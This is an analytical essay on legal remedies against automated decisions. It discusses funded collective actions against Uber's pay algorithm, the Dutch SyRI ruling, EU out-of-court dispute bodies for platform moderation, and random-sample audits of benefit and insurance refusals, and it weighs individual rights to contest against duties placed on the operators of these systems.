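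In November 2025 a sister foundation, Worker Info Exchange International, sent Uber a formal warning over its pay algorithm. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told its member unions in a letter, *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), that it was cooperating. The foundation filed its collective action in Amsterdam in September 2026, for drivers in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. It alleges that Uber unlawfully trained the algorithm on drivers' past data, and that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, 2026). Uber categorically rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

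If the claimed average held for only 10,000 drivers, the total would be £53 million a year. That explains why a commercial funder, Innsworth Capital, has agreed to finance the claim, as Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber's algorithmic pay systems* reports.

### The SyRI coalition

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch government system that combined data from many public bodies to find people likely to commit welfare or tax fraud. It did not automatically notify the people it flagged, so they would have had trouble starting a case.

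Organisations sued the state instead. The Hague District Court (2020) lists as claimants the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), two privacy groups, an association of independent healthcare practices, the national council of benefit claimants and two private individuals. The trade union federation FNV joined them. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, also represented Worker Info Exchange in the Amsterdam cases, so the claimants' side had some of the experience that Galanter thought only repeat players acquire.

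The lawyer recalled in an online discussion on Edgeryders that building the coalition took a lot of effort. The claimants first tried to obtain the algorithm and its risk indicators through a freedom of information request. The Digital Freedom Fund, a European foundation, paid for at least part of the lawsuit with a grant of €60,990, according to its page *The “SyRI” welfare fraud risk-scoring algorithm*.

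In February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that the system was not transparent or verifiable enough, and declared that the legislation had no binding effect (Rechtspraak, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court's own summary). The government did not appeal. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 because of the lawsuit.

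The grant was small by the standards of group litigation, and the ruling ended SyRI for everyone. But the ruling did not reopen any investigation that SyRI had prompted, and nobody received compensation. Other scoring also continued, and a year later Rotterdam's audit office was still criticizing the city's own welfare model.

### Grants and legal aid in 2025 and 2026

Grants of this kind are hard to get. Digital Freedom Fund's *DFF Annual Report 2024* says that demand for its litigation funding that year was the highest it had seen, with applications for work in 25 countries. Applicants included groups of gig workers, asylum seekers and older people. Cases about government software need grants more than most because winning them seldom brings damages. Civio's lawsuit over BOSCO, for instance, sought access to the program's source code.

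The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for civil legal aid in the United States, had $560 million for 2025. The White House proposed shutting it down in 2026, but Congress kept it funded. Even with federal funding, the corporation estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or too little, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

Lawyers have been more willing to challenge algorithmic decisions when they expect to be paid. In May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a single age-discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applications for many employers. The statute they rely on requires a losing defendant to pay the applicants' lawyers. Each applicant still has to opt in, and few will do so unless they know which employers used the software.

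### Whom funded litigation serves

Critics say that outside funding leads to lawsuits that mainly benefit the funders. Osborne Clarke warns of excessive litigation and of cases in which the injured people get almost nothing.

Suppose a funder advances the 1,000 borrowers' €170,000 in costs and agrees to pay whatever they owe the lender if they lose. In return, it takes 25% of any compensation, plus the €30,000 the lender contributes to costs if they win. Each borrower who wins then gets €900 of the €1,200. The funder makes €160,000 if the case succeeds and loses €200,000 if it fails, so at a 60% chance of winning it gains €16,000 on average. At a 40% chance, it would need about 37% of the compensation to break even, which would leave each borrower with €756. Claimants with weaker cases therefore keep less, but still more than a borrower on her own, who would recover nothing.

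A more serious problem is who decides when to settle. Innsworth, the funder in the new Uber case, also paid for a British claim against Mastercard on behalf of tens of millions of consumers. The claimants' representative had valued the claim at up to £14 billion but settled for £200 million. Innsworth opposed the settlement as too low, although critics usually fear that funders will push for quick, low settlements. A tribunal approved it in 2025, reserving half the money for consumers.

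Courts can limit these conflicts. Under the Representative Actions Directive, a funder may not steer the association's decisions against consumers' interests or finance a case against its own competitor. Dutch law requires the suing organisation to keep sufficient control of the claim. A judge can enforce these rules only after reading the funding agreement, and a funder can still refuse to pay for an appeal it disagrees with.

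Rules of this kind don't change which cases commercial funders choose. These funders would have had no reason to pay for the SyRI case, and they have good reason to prefer claims for lost pay over claims to enforce a right to reasons. Commercial funding adds to what unions, foundations and public bodies do, but it cannot replace them where the remedy is a better procedure.

### When the platform pays

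Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, social media users can take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified, and the platform pays the body's fee. Users can contest a removed post, a suspended account, or the platform's refusal to remove something they reported, whether software or a moderator made the decision. Users who lose do not have to reimburse the platform unless they manifestly acted in bad faith, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) report in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that eleven bodies now exist and none charges users.

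One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, announced at its launch that platforms would pay around €100 a case (Gulf News' *Appeals centre to referee EU social media disputes* (2024)), a small fraction of the borrower's €8,000. The two sets of figures below come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) and EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), and cover periods that overlap by six months.

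| | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | more than 24,000 | 43,000 |
| Eligible disputes | 12,400 | more than 19,600 |
| Decisions after seeing the content | 2,907 | nearly 5,000 |
| Platform overruled in those decisions | 59% | 74% |

Many complaints had merit even though access was free. About half the disputes were ineligible, mostly because they fell outside the centre's remit or lacked information, but when reviewers saw the content, users were usually right. Campaign groups that report hate speech in bulk raised the success rate in the first period. They accounted for more than 1,000 of the 2,907 decisions and won 68% of them, so everyone else won roughly 54% of theirs.

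The centre's other 7,378 decisions in that period were default rulings, made in the user's favour because the platform had not supplied the content. Users disputing account suspensions, the nearest equivalent to a driver's deactivation, fared worst. They sent more than 5,000 eligible requests. The centre could properly review fewer than 150, and it decided 35% of those for the user. Platforms sometimes refuse to take part, arguing that they suspended the account for the user's behaviour and that Article 21 does not cover this. In ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), the dispute bodies reply that a suspension for repeatedly posting forbidden content results directly from what the user shared, so Article 21 covers it whatever the platform calls it. They say the platforms' argument has excluded thousands of cases.

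Winning often changes nothing, because the decisions are not binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that cases at User Rights, a German dispute body, ended in line with its recommendation nearly 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Fewer than 7% of the people who complained about Meta got what they wanted. Staff of User Rights and of a company that sells moderation software to platforms wrote the paper. They have an interest in the system's growth, but that gives them no reason to make their own decisions look ineffective.

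Few people use the system. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in the Act's first two years and won about 30% of the time. That leaves about 58 million lost complaints a year, or about 1,300 for every dispute the Appeals Centre received in its latest period. Other bodies take cases too, but their caseload would have to be vastly larger to change that ratio much. The dispute bodies say platforms hide the option. After one platform's internal review, for example, users have to open a link labelled "Information for people in the EU" to find it.

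Sullivan and colleagues, who work with a platform industry group, argue that the lack of a user fee rewards quantity over quality. They cite a laboratory experiment in which complainants paid a noticeable fee, refunded if they won, and outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate. The final law made the fee optional, and competition for users then drove it to zero. A body that earns money per case has a reason to accept doubtful ones. But the reversal rates suggest that weak complaints are not the main problem, and a fee would not make Meta hand over the content or restore an account.

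The platforms' money also raises doubts about independence. The Appeals Centre started with a $15 million grant from a trust that Meta had set up, which drew complaints about conflicts of interest (Compliance Week's *Meta-backed EU appeals body facing conflicts of interest concerns*). Coimisiún na Meán (2025), the Irish regulator that certified the Centre, says Meta had given up control of the trust's assets and that the grant could not be renewed or revoked. The Centre overrules Meta in more than half the cases it can review, so it does not look captured by the company.

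*Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published for the European Commission in November 2026, lists fees and the implementation of decisions among five problem areas. Hungary could supply some of the missing evidence on fees. Its dispute body charged users about €10 until March 2026, when the regulator cut the fee to zero. Comparing its cases from before and after the change would give a first estimate of how many people a €10 fee deters and of whether their complaints were weaker than those of people who paid.

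## Whether low use shows that individual rights are the wrong tool

Few people bring a challenge even when it is free. The Appeals Centre received about one dispute for every 1,300 complaints that users had already lost with a platform. Some legal scholars have long thought that lawmakers expect too much of individual rights. In its bluntest form, their argument runs:

1. People seldom use the rights.
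2. Many of the decisions that nobody challenges are wrong.
3. People stay silent because they do not know their rights, cannot afford to use them or fear the consequences, and not because they are satisfied.
4. No affordable increase in staff, advice or funding would change this.

Lawmakers should therefore replace the rights with duties on the organisations that run the systems.

### Who makes the argument

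In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) wrote that most people are "too time-poor, resource-poor, and lacking in the necessary expertise" to use an explanation. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", by analogy with the privacy notices that people accept without reading. They saw more promise in impact assessments before launch, certification, and remedies for groups. In a follow-up article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they asked whether the aim should be a "right to better decisions".

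Solove (2023), in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, makes a similar case about privacy law in general. According to a study he cites, reading every relevant privacy notice would take a person more than 200 hours a year. He objects that commentators then treat inaction as proof that people do not care about privacy.

Neither article goes as far as the conclusion above. Solove says rights should be a "supporting actor" and certainly belong in privacy laws. Edwards and Veale wanted lawyers to make fuller use of other parts of the GDPR, and did not propose repealing the rights. In 2017 they considered the legal basis for a right to an explanation shaky and trade secrets a serious barrier. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling for CK, the customer who was refused a €10 phone contract, answered much of that, but their practical doubts remain.

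The argument is most convincing for harms that no individual can see. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names on two websites and recorded the advertisements Google's system displayed. On one site, a name associated with Black Americans was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. As Edwards and Veale point out, it is hard to say that the software made a decision about any one person. Someone who saw the advertisement would not know that a search for another name brought up something else, and Sweeney found the pattern only by testing many names.

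### How many unchallenged refusals are wrong

Appeal figures alone cannot show that many unchallenged decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 applications in a year, people appeal 10,000 of the refusals, and reviewers reverse 8,000. If we assume for simplicity that the reviewers are always right, 8,000 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 2,000 were correct.

Nobody has reviewed the other 90,000 refusals. The agency could have made anywhere from 8,000 wrong refusals, if all of those were correct, to 98,000, if all were wrong. The appeal figures do not narrow that range.

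Nobody knows how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. A critic of the agency might apply the 80% reversal rate to them and get 72,000 more errors, while the agency could reply that people with good cases appealed and the rest knew they did not qualify. The range is similarly wide for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, where insurers could have wrongly refused anywhere between 380,000 and about four million requests in 2024.

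The agency could narrow the range by re-examining a random sample of 400 unappealed refusals. Staff who had not worked on these cases would review them alongside some approved applications, so that they could not assume every file was a refusal. At an hour per refusal, the 400 would take one person about 11 weeks. The table gives three possible results, each with a 95% confidence interval.

| Wrong refusals among the 400 | Estimate for all 90,000 | Likely range | Share of all wrong refusals that appeals corrected |
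|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,800 | 800 to 3,500 | 82% |
| 48 | 10,800 | 8,000 to 14,000 | 43% |
| 160 | 36,000 | 32,000 to 40,000 | 18% |

If the sample contained eight errors, appeals would be correcting most mistakes and low use would not be a concern, but if it contained 160, the agency would have a serious problem that did not show in its appeal figures.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, examined 250 requests that 15 of the largest insurers had refused in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. The reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

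The 13% rate is far below the 80.7% of appealed refusals that insurers reversed in 2024, which confirms that appealed cases are a poor guide to the rest. But if 13% of refusals were also wrong in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests that year, more than the 380,000 successful appeals could have corrected. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, notes that the insurers in the study reversed only 3% of their refusals.

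HHS OIG also identified causes in the sample: insurers had applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, asked for unnecessary documents, and made mistakes in manual reviews and in their systems. An insurer can fix a wrong criterion for all patients with a single correction.

American states take such samples for unemployment benefits. Every week they draw paid and denied claims at random, and investigators audit them, according to the Department of Labor. The programme is mandatory for states, as NELP's *Workers Denied How to Diagnose and Prevent Improper Unemployment Insurance Denials* (2025) explains. NELP, a workers' rights organisation, uses it to look for states that wrongly refuse claims. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gave states instructions for completing their 2025 samples, so the programme was still running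 last December.

A specimen report from the Department of Labor for an invented "State ZZ" illustrates how precise the results are. The state had refused 24,304 claims because the applicants had not earned enough. Investigators completed 128 cases and estimated that 11.55% of these refusals were improper, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points, or between about 1,400 and 4,300 people. A larger sample would narrow that range. Refusals based on how the person had left a job were improper in less than 1% of cases, so a single average for all refusals would have hidden the higher error rate among refusals based on earnings.

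### Two agencies with no appeals

Imagine two towns whose benefit agencies each refuse 10,000 applications a year and receive no appeals. Northtown's software is accurate, and its letters explain each refusal clearly. Southtown's software wrongly refuses one applicant in four, and its letters say only "not eligible" and do not mention a right to appeal.

The two agencies have identical appeal statistics, so a legislator who took low use as proof that appeals were useless would abolish them in both towns. In Northtown this would do no harm at first, but residents would have no way to object if next year's software update went wrong. In Southtown, 2,500 people would lose a right that many of them might have used if they had known about it, and the agency would be rewarded for its uninformative letters.

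A defender of appeals who assumed that people who don't appeal always lack knowledge would make the opposite mistake and pay for advisers in Northtown, where nobody needs them.

Re-examining 100 refusals from each town would quickly tell the two towns apart, since investigators should find about 25 errors in Southtown and almost none in Northtown. Southtown could also send a better letter, with the reason and an appeal form, to a randomly chosen half of the people it refuses. If appeals came only from that half, the old letter had been stopping people from appealing. If none came, either the new letter was still not good enough or something else, such as fear or the effort involved, was deterring people.

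### Why people stay silent

In practice, people don't use these rights for several reasons. Nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they could ask for a human to intervene, and people on Medicaid may fear having to repay the cost of care they receive during an appeal. But some refusals, such as those for duplicate bills, give people nothing to appeal. Without a test like Southtown's letters, nobody can tell how much each reason contributes to low use.

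How often people use a right also depends heavily on which right it is. Americans appeal refused disability claims far more often than refused medical bills, and Brazilian judges cited the right of review in 230 rulings in one year. So the claim that no affordable measure could change how often people use their rights is too sweeping.

Europe's "right to be forgotten" is a good counterexample. A 2014 ruling by the Court of Justice lets people ask search engines to remove certain results from searches for their name. According to Solove, Google received about 800,000 requests in the following year and later about 500,000 a year, and granted roughly half. Solove thinks this is few for the EU's population and points out that the information often remains available elsewhere. But the number of requests is far higher than any known number of challenges to automated decisions in Europe.

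People can find an unwanted search result by typing their own name and complain by filling in a form. A refused borrower cannot look up the reason for the refusal so easily, but a lender could at least include the reason and a reply form in the refusal letter, which costs little. This would not help a job applicant who never learns that software ranked them 1,400th. The claim that more capacity would not help is much more plausible for that applicant.

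### What a right to contest adds

Even if all four premises were true, they would not show that duties should replace rights, because the two can work together. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest in addition to rules for whole systems. They wrote for American readers when most US proposals relied on audits and impact assessments, and they see such a right as a continuation of the due process tradition.

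An accurate system still makes some mistakes. Solove quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who say that the people it gets wrong may find "cold comfort" in greater accuracy overall. Someone wrongly refused a benefit still needs it, and an appeal has to address their case, which an audit may never reach.

Kaminski and Urban also show that a right to contest can be set out in precise rules or as a general standard, and can cover only procedure or also give people a substantive right to a certain outcome. Article 22 of the GDPR is mostly a procedural standard, since it lets a person contest a decision without specifying what the controller must do next.

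Under American credit card law, a customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and it may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. A borrower refused a loan in Europe has no comparable timetable, so low use of Article 22 may partly reflect how vague the right is.

The second reply is that challenges reveal faults in the system itself. Landau and colleagues list several ways a decision can go wrong: the training data may be biased, the program may misstate the law, the person's data may be out of date, or an official may misread the output. One appeal can expose any of these faults. If many appeals do, the agency should be able to stop using the system, and Landau and colleagues want designers to plan for this from the start.

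Some errors are hard to find without hearing from the person affected. Suppose people have a legal right to medically necessary care, and software measures necessity with 12 questions. Testers who use the same 12 questions will confirm its results. Only a patient whose condition the questions do not cover can point out what is missing. Landau and colleagues therefore want people to be able to present legally relevant facts even if the software doesn't use them. For the same reason, investigators who re-examine a sample of cases should contact the applicants as well as read their files.

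A single complaint can also start a case that covers thousands of people. A complaint by about 170 French drivers led to the €825 million fine on Uber. In the United States, Sergio Ramirez learned from a car salesperson that his credit report linked him to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names and wrongly flagged more than 8,000 people. Ramirez sued on behalf of all of them, though most did not know they had been flagged.

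Solove, who describes the case, offers support for both sides by pointing out that regulators often learn of violations from individuals, but that people complain mainly about what they can see, such as an ignored request. Regulators that act only on complaints will miss violations of the kind Sweeney found.

### Matching the process to the risk

A third position is that uniform rights for all uses of AI are a mistake. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about public benefits, starting from the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Its co-authors include Daniel Ho, who also co-wrote the proposals on merit staff.

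They describe how an unemployment office might use AI, roughly in order of its influence on the outcome:

- collecting documents into one file;
- turning scanned forms into text;
- summarising or translating documents;
- checking draft decisions for errors;
- grouping similar cases;
- answering claimants' questions;
- flagging suspected fraud;
- drafting a decision for an official; and
- deciding the claim alone.

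Michigan's fraud system belongs near the end of this list. A right to opt out of AI, or to demand human review of every use, would apply to the scanner as much as to the fraud system. Suppose an office handles a million claims, and 10% of claimants opt out of software that checks forms for blank answers. If staff need ten minutes to check each form, they will spend almost 17,000 hours on it, enough to decide more than 8,000 appeals at two hours each. Everyone who appeals would wait longer, and the opt-out would protect hardly anyone. Delay is already a danger, since the share of unemployment benefits that states paid on time fell from 97% to below 60% when claims rose in the pandemic.

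Martin and colleagues would therefore scrutinise more autonomous systems more closely, and have staff regularly check a random sample of each system's outputs. This is sensible, but autonomy is an imperfect measure of risk. If a scanner reads a monthly income of $1,200 as $12,000, the claimant may lose the benefit, especially if the official sees only the scanner's output. An agency cannot know that a simple tool is harmless without testing it.

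The position also fits American benefits better than European credit. Americans who lose a benefit can usually get a hearing, so Martin and colleagues are mainly criticising extra procedures. A European refused a loan by software may have no general right to a second decision apart from Article 22. Removing the Article 22 right because the software seems low-risk could leave that person with no general right to a second decision.

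The White House adopted some of their suggestions in its March 2024 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, but kept only two categories, systems that affect rights and all others. The 2025 memorandum that replaced it also has two, "high-impact" AI and everything else.

### Protections that work without a request

Duties protect people who never learn of a decision, but enforcing them still takes staff, skills and money. A regulator without the resources to handle complaints may not have enough for inspections either, but one inspection can cover thousands of decisions.

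The simplest duty is a ban. American credit agencies generally may not report civil judgments more than seven years old or bankruptcies more than ten years old, and employers may not discriminate on the basis of genetic information. People are protected without having to ask. Bans are much harder to enforce when only the company has the evidence than when outsiders can spot a violation, as they can by comparing the dates in a credit report with court records.

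Article 22 belongs in the second group because the proof that no human made a decision is usually in the company's logs. The Court of Justice read it as a prohibition in *SCHUFA*, and it also includes a right to contest decisions, so European lawmakers do not have to choose between the two.

Another protection is an automatic second check, like the independent review that follows when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal. A state could go further and have a second official check every benefit cut before it takes effect, instead of continuing payments only for people who request a hearing in time. The second official might simply approve everything. The agency could test for this by adding 50 files with known errors to the official's normal work. If the official catches only five, the check is nearly worthless, and the agency should allow more time for it or drop it.

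A machine could also do the second check. Edwards and Veale mention other scholars' proposal to let people appeal from a human to a machine, the reverse of what Article 22 assumes. Software could cheaply recheck every refusal by a tired clerk, but it would repeat the clerk's mistake if both relied on the same wrong record.

Duties to test are the most ambitious of these protections. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to assess the impact of high-risk processing before it starts. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the system. Edwards and Veale thought these duties could be very effective, but feared they would produce more form-filling than change. They also noted the poor record of voluntary privacy seals.

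The TransUnion case supports their fear. American law required credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", but TransUnion matched people to the list by name alone. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other companies to claim damages over the false matches. The Court held that the other roughly 6,000 had suffered no concrete injury. Because no regulator was checking the matches, the duty did little to protect them.

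A duty to test therefore needs an outside examiner, published results and an obligation to act on them. Suppose the sample of 400 refusals turns up 48 errors, 30 of them because the program counts a child's scholarship as the parent's income. The agency can correct the program and rerun all 90,000 unappealed refusals. It would find about 6,750 people with the same error and could pay them without waiting for appeals.
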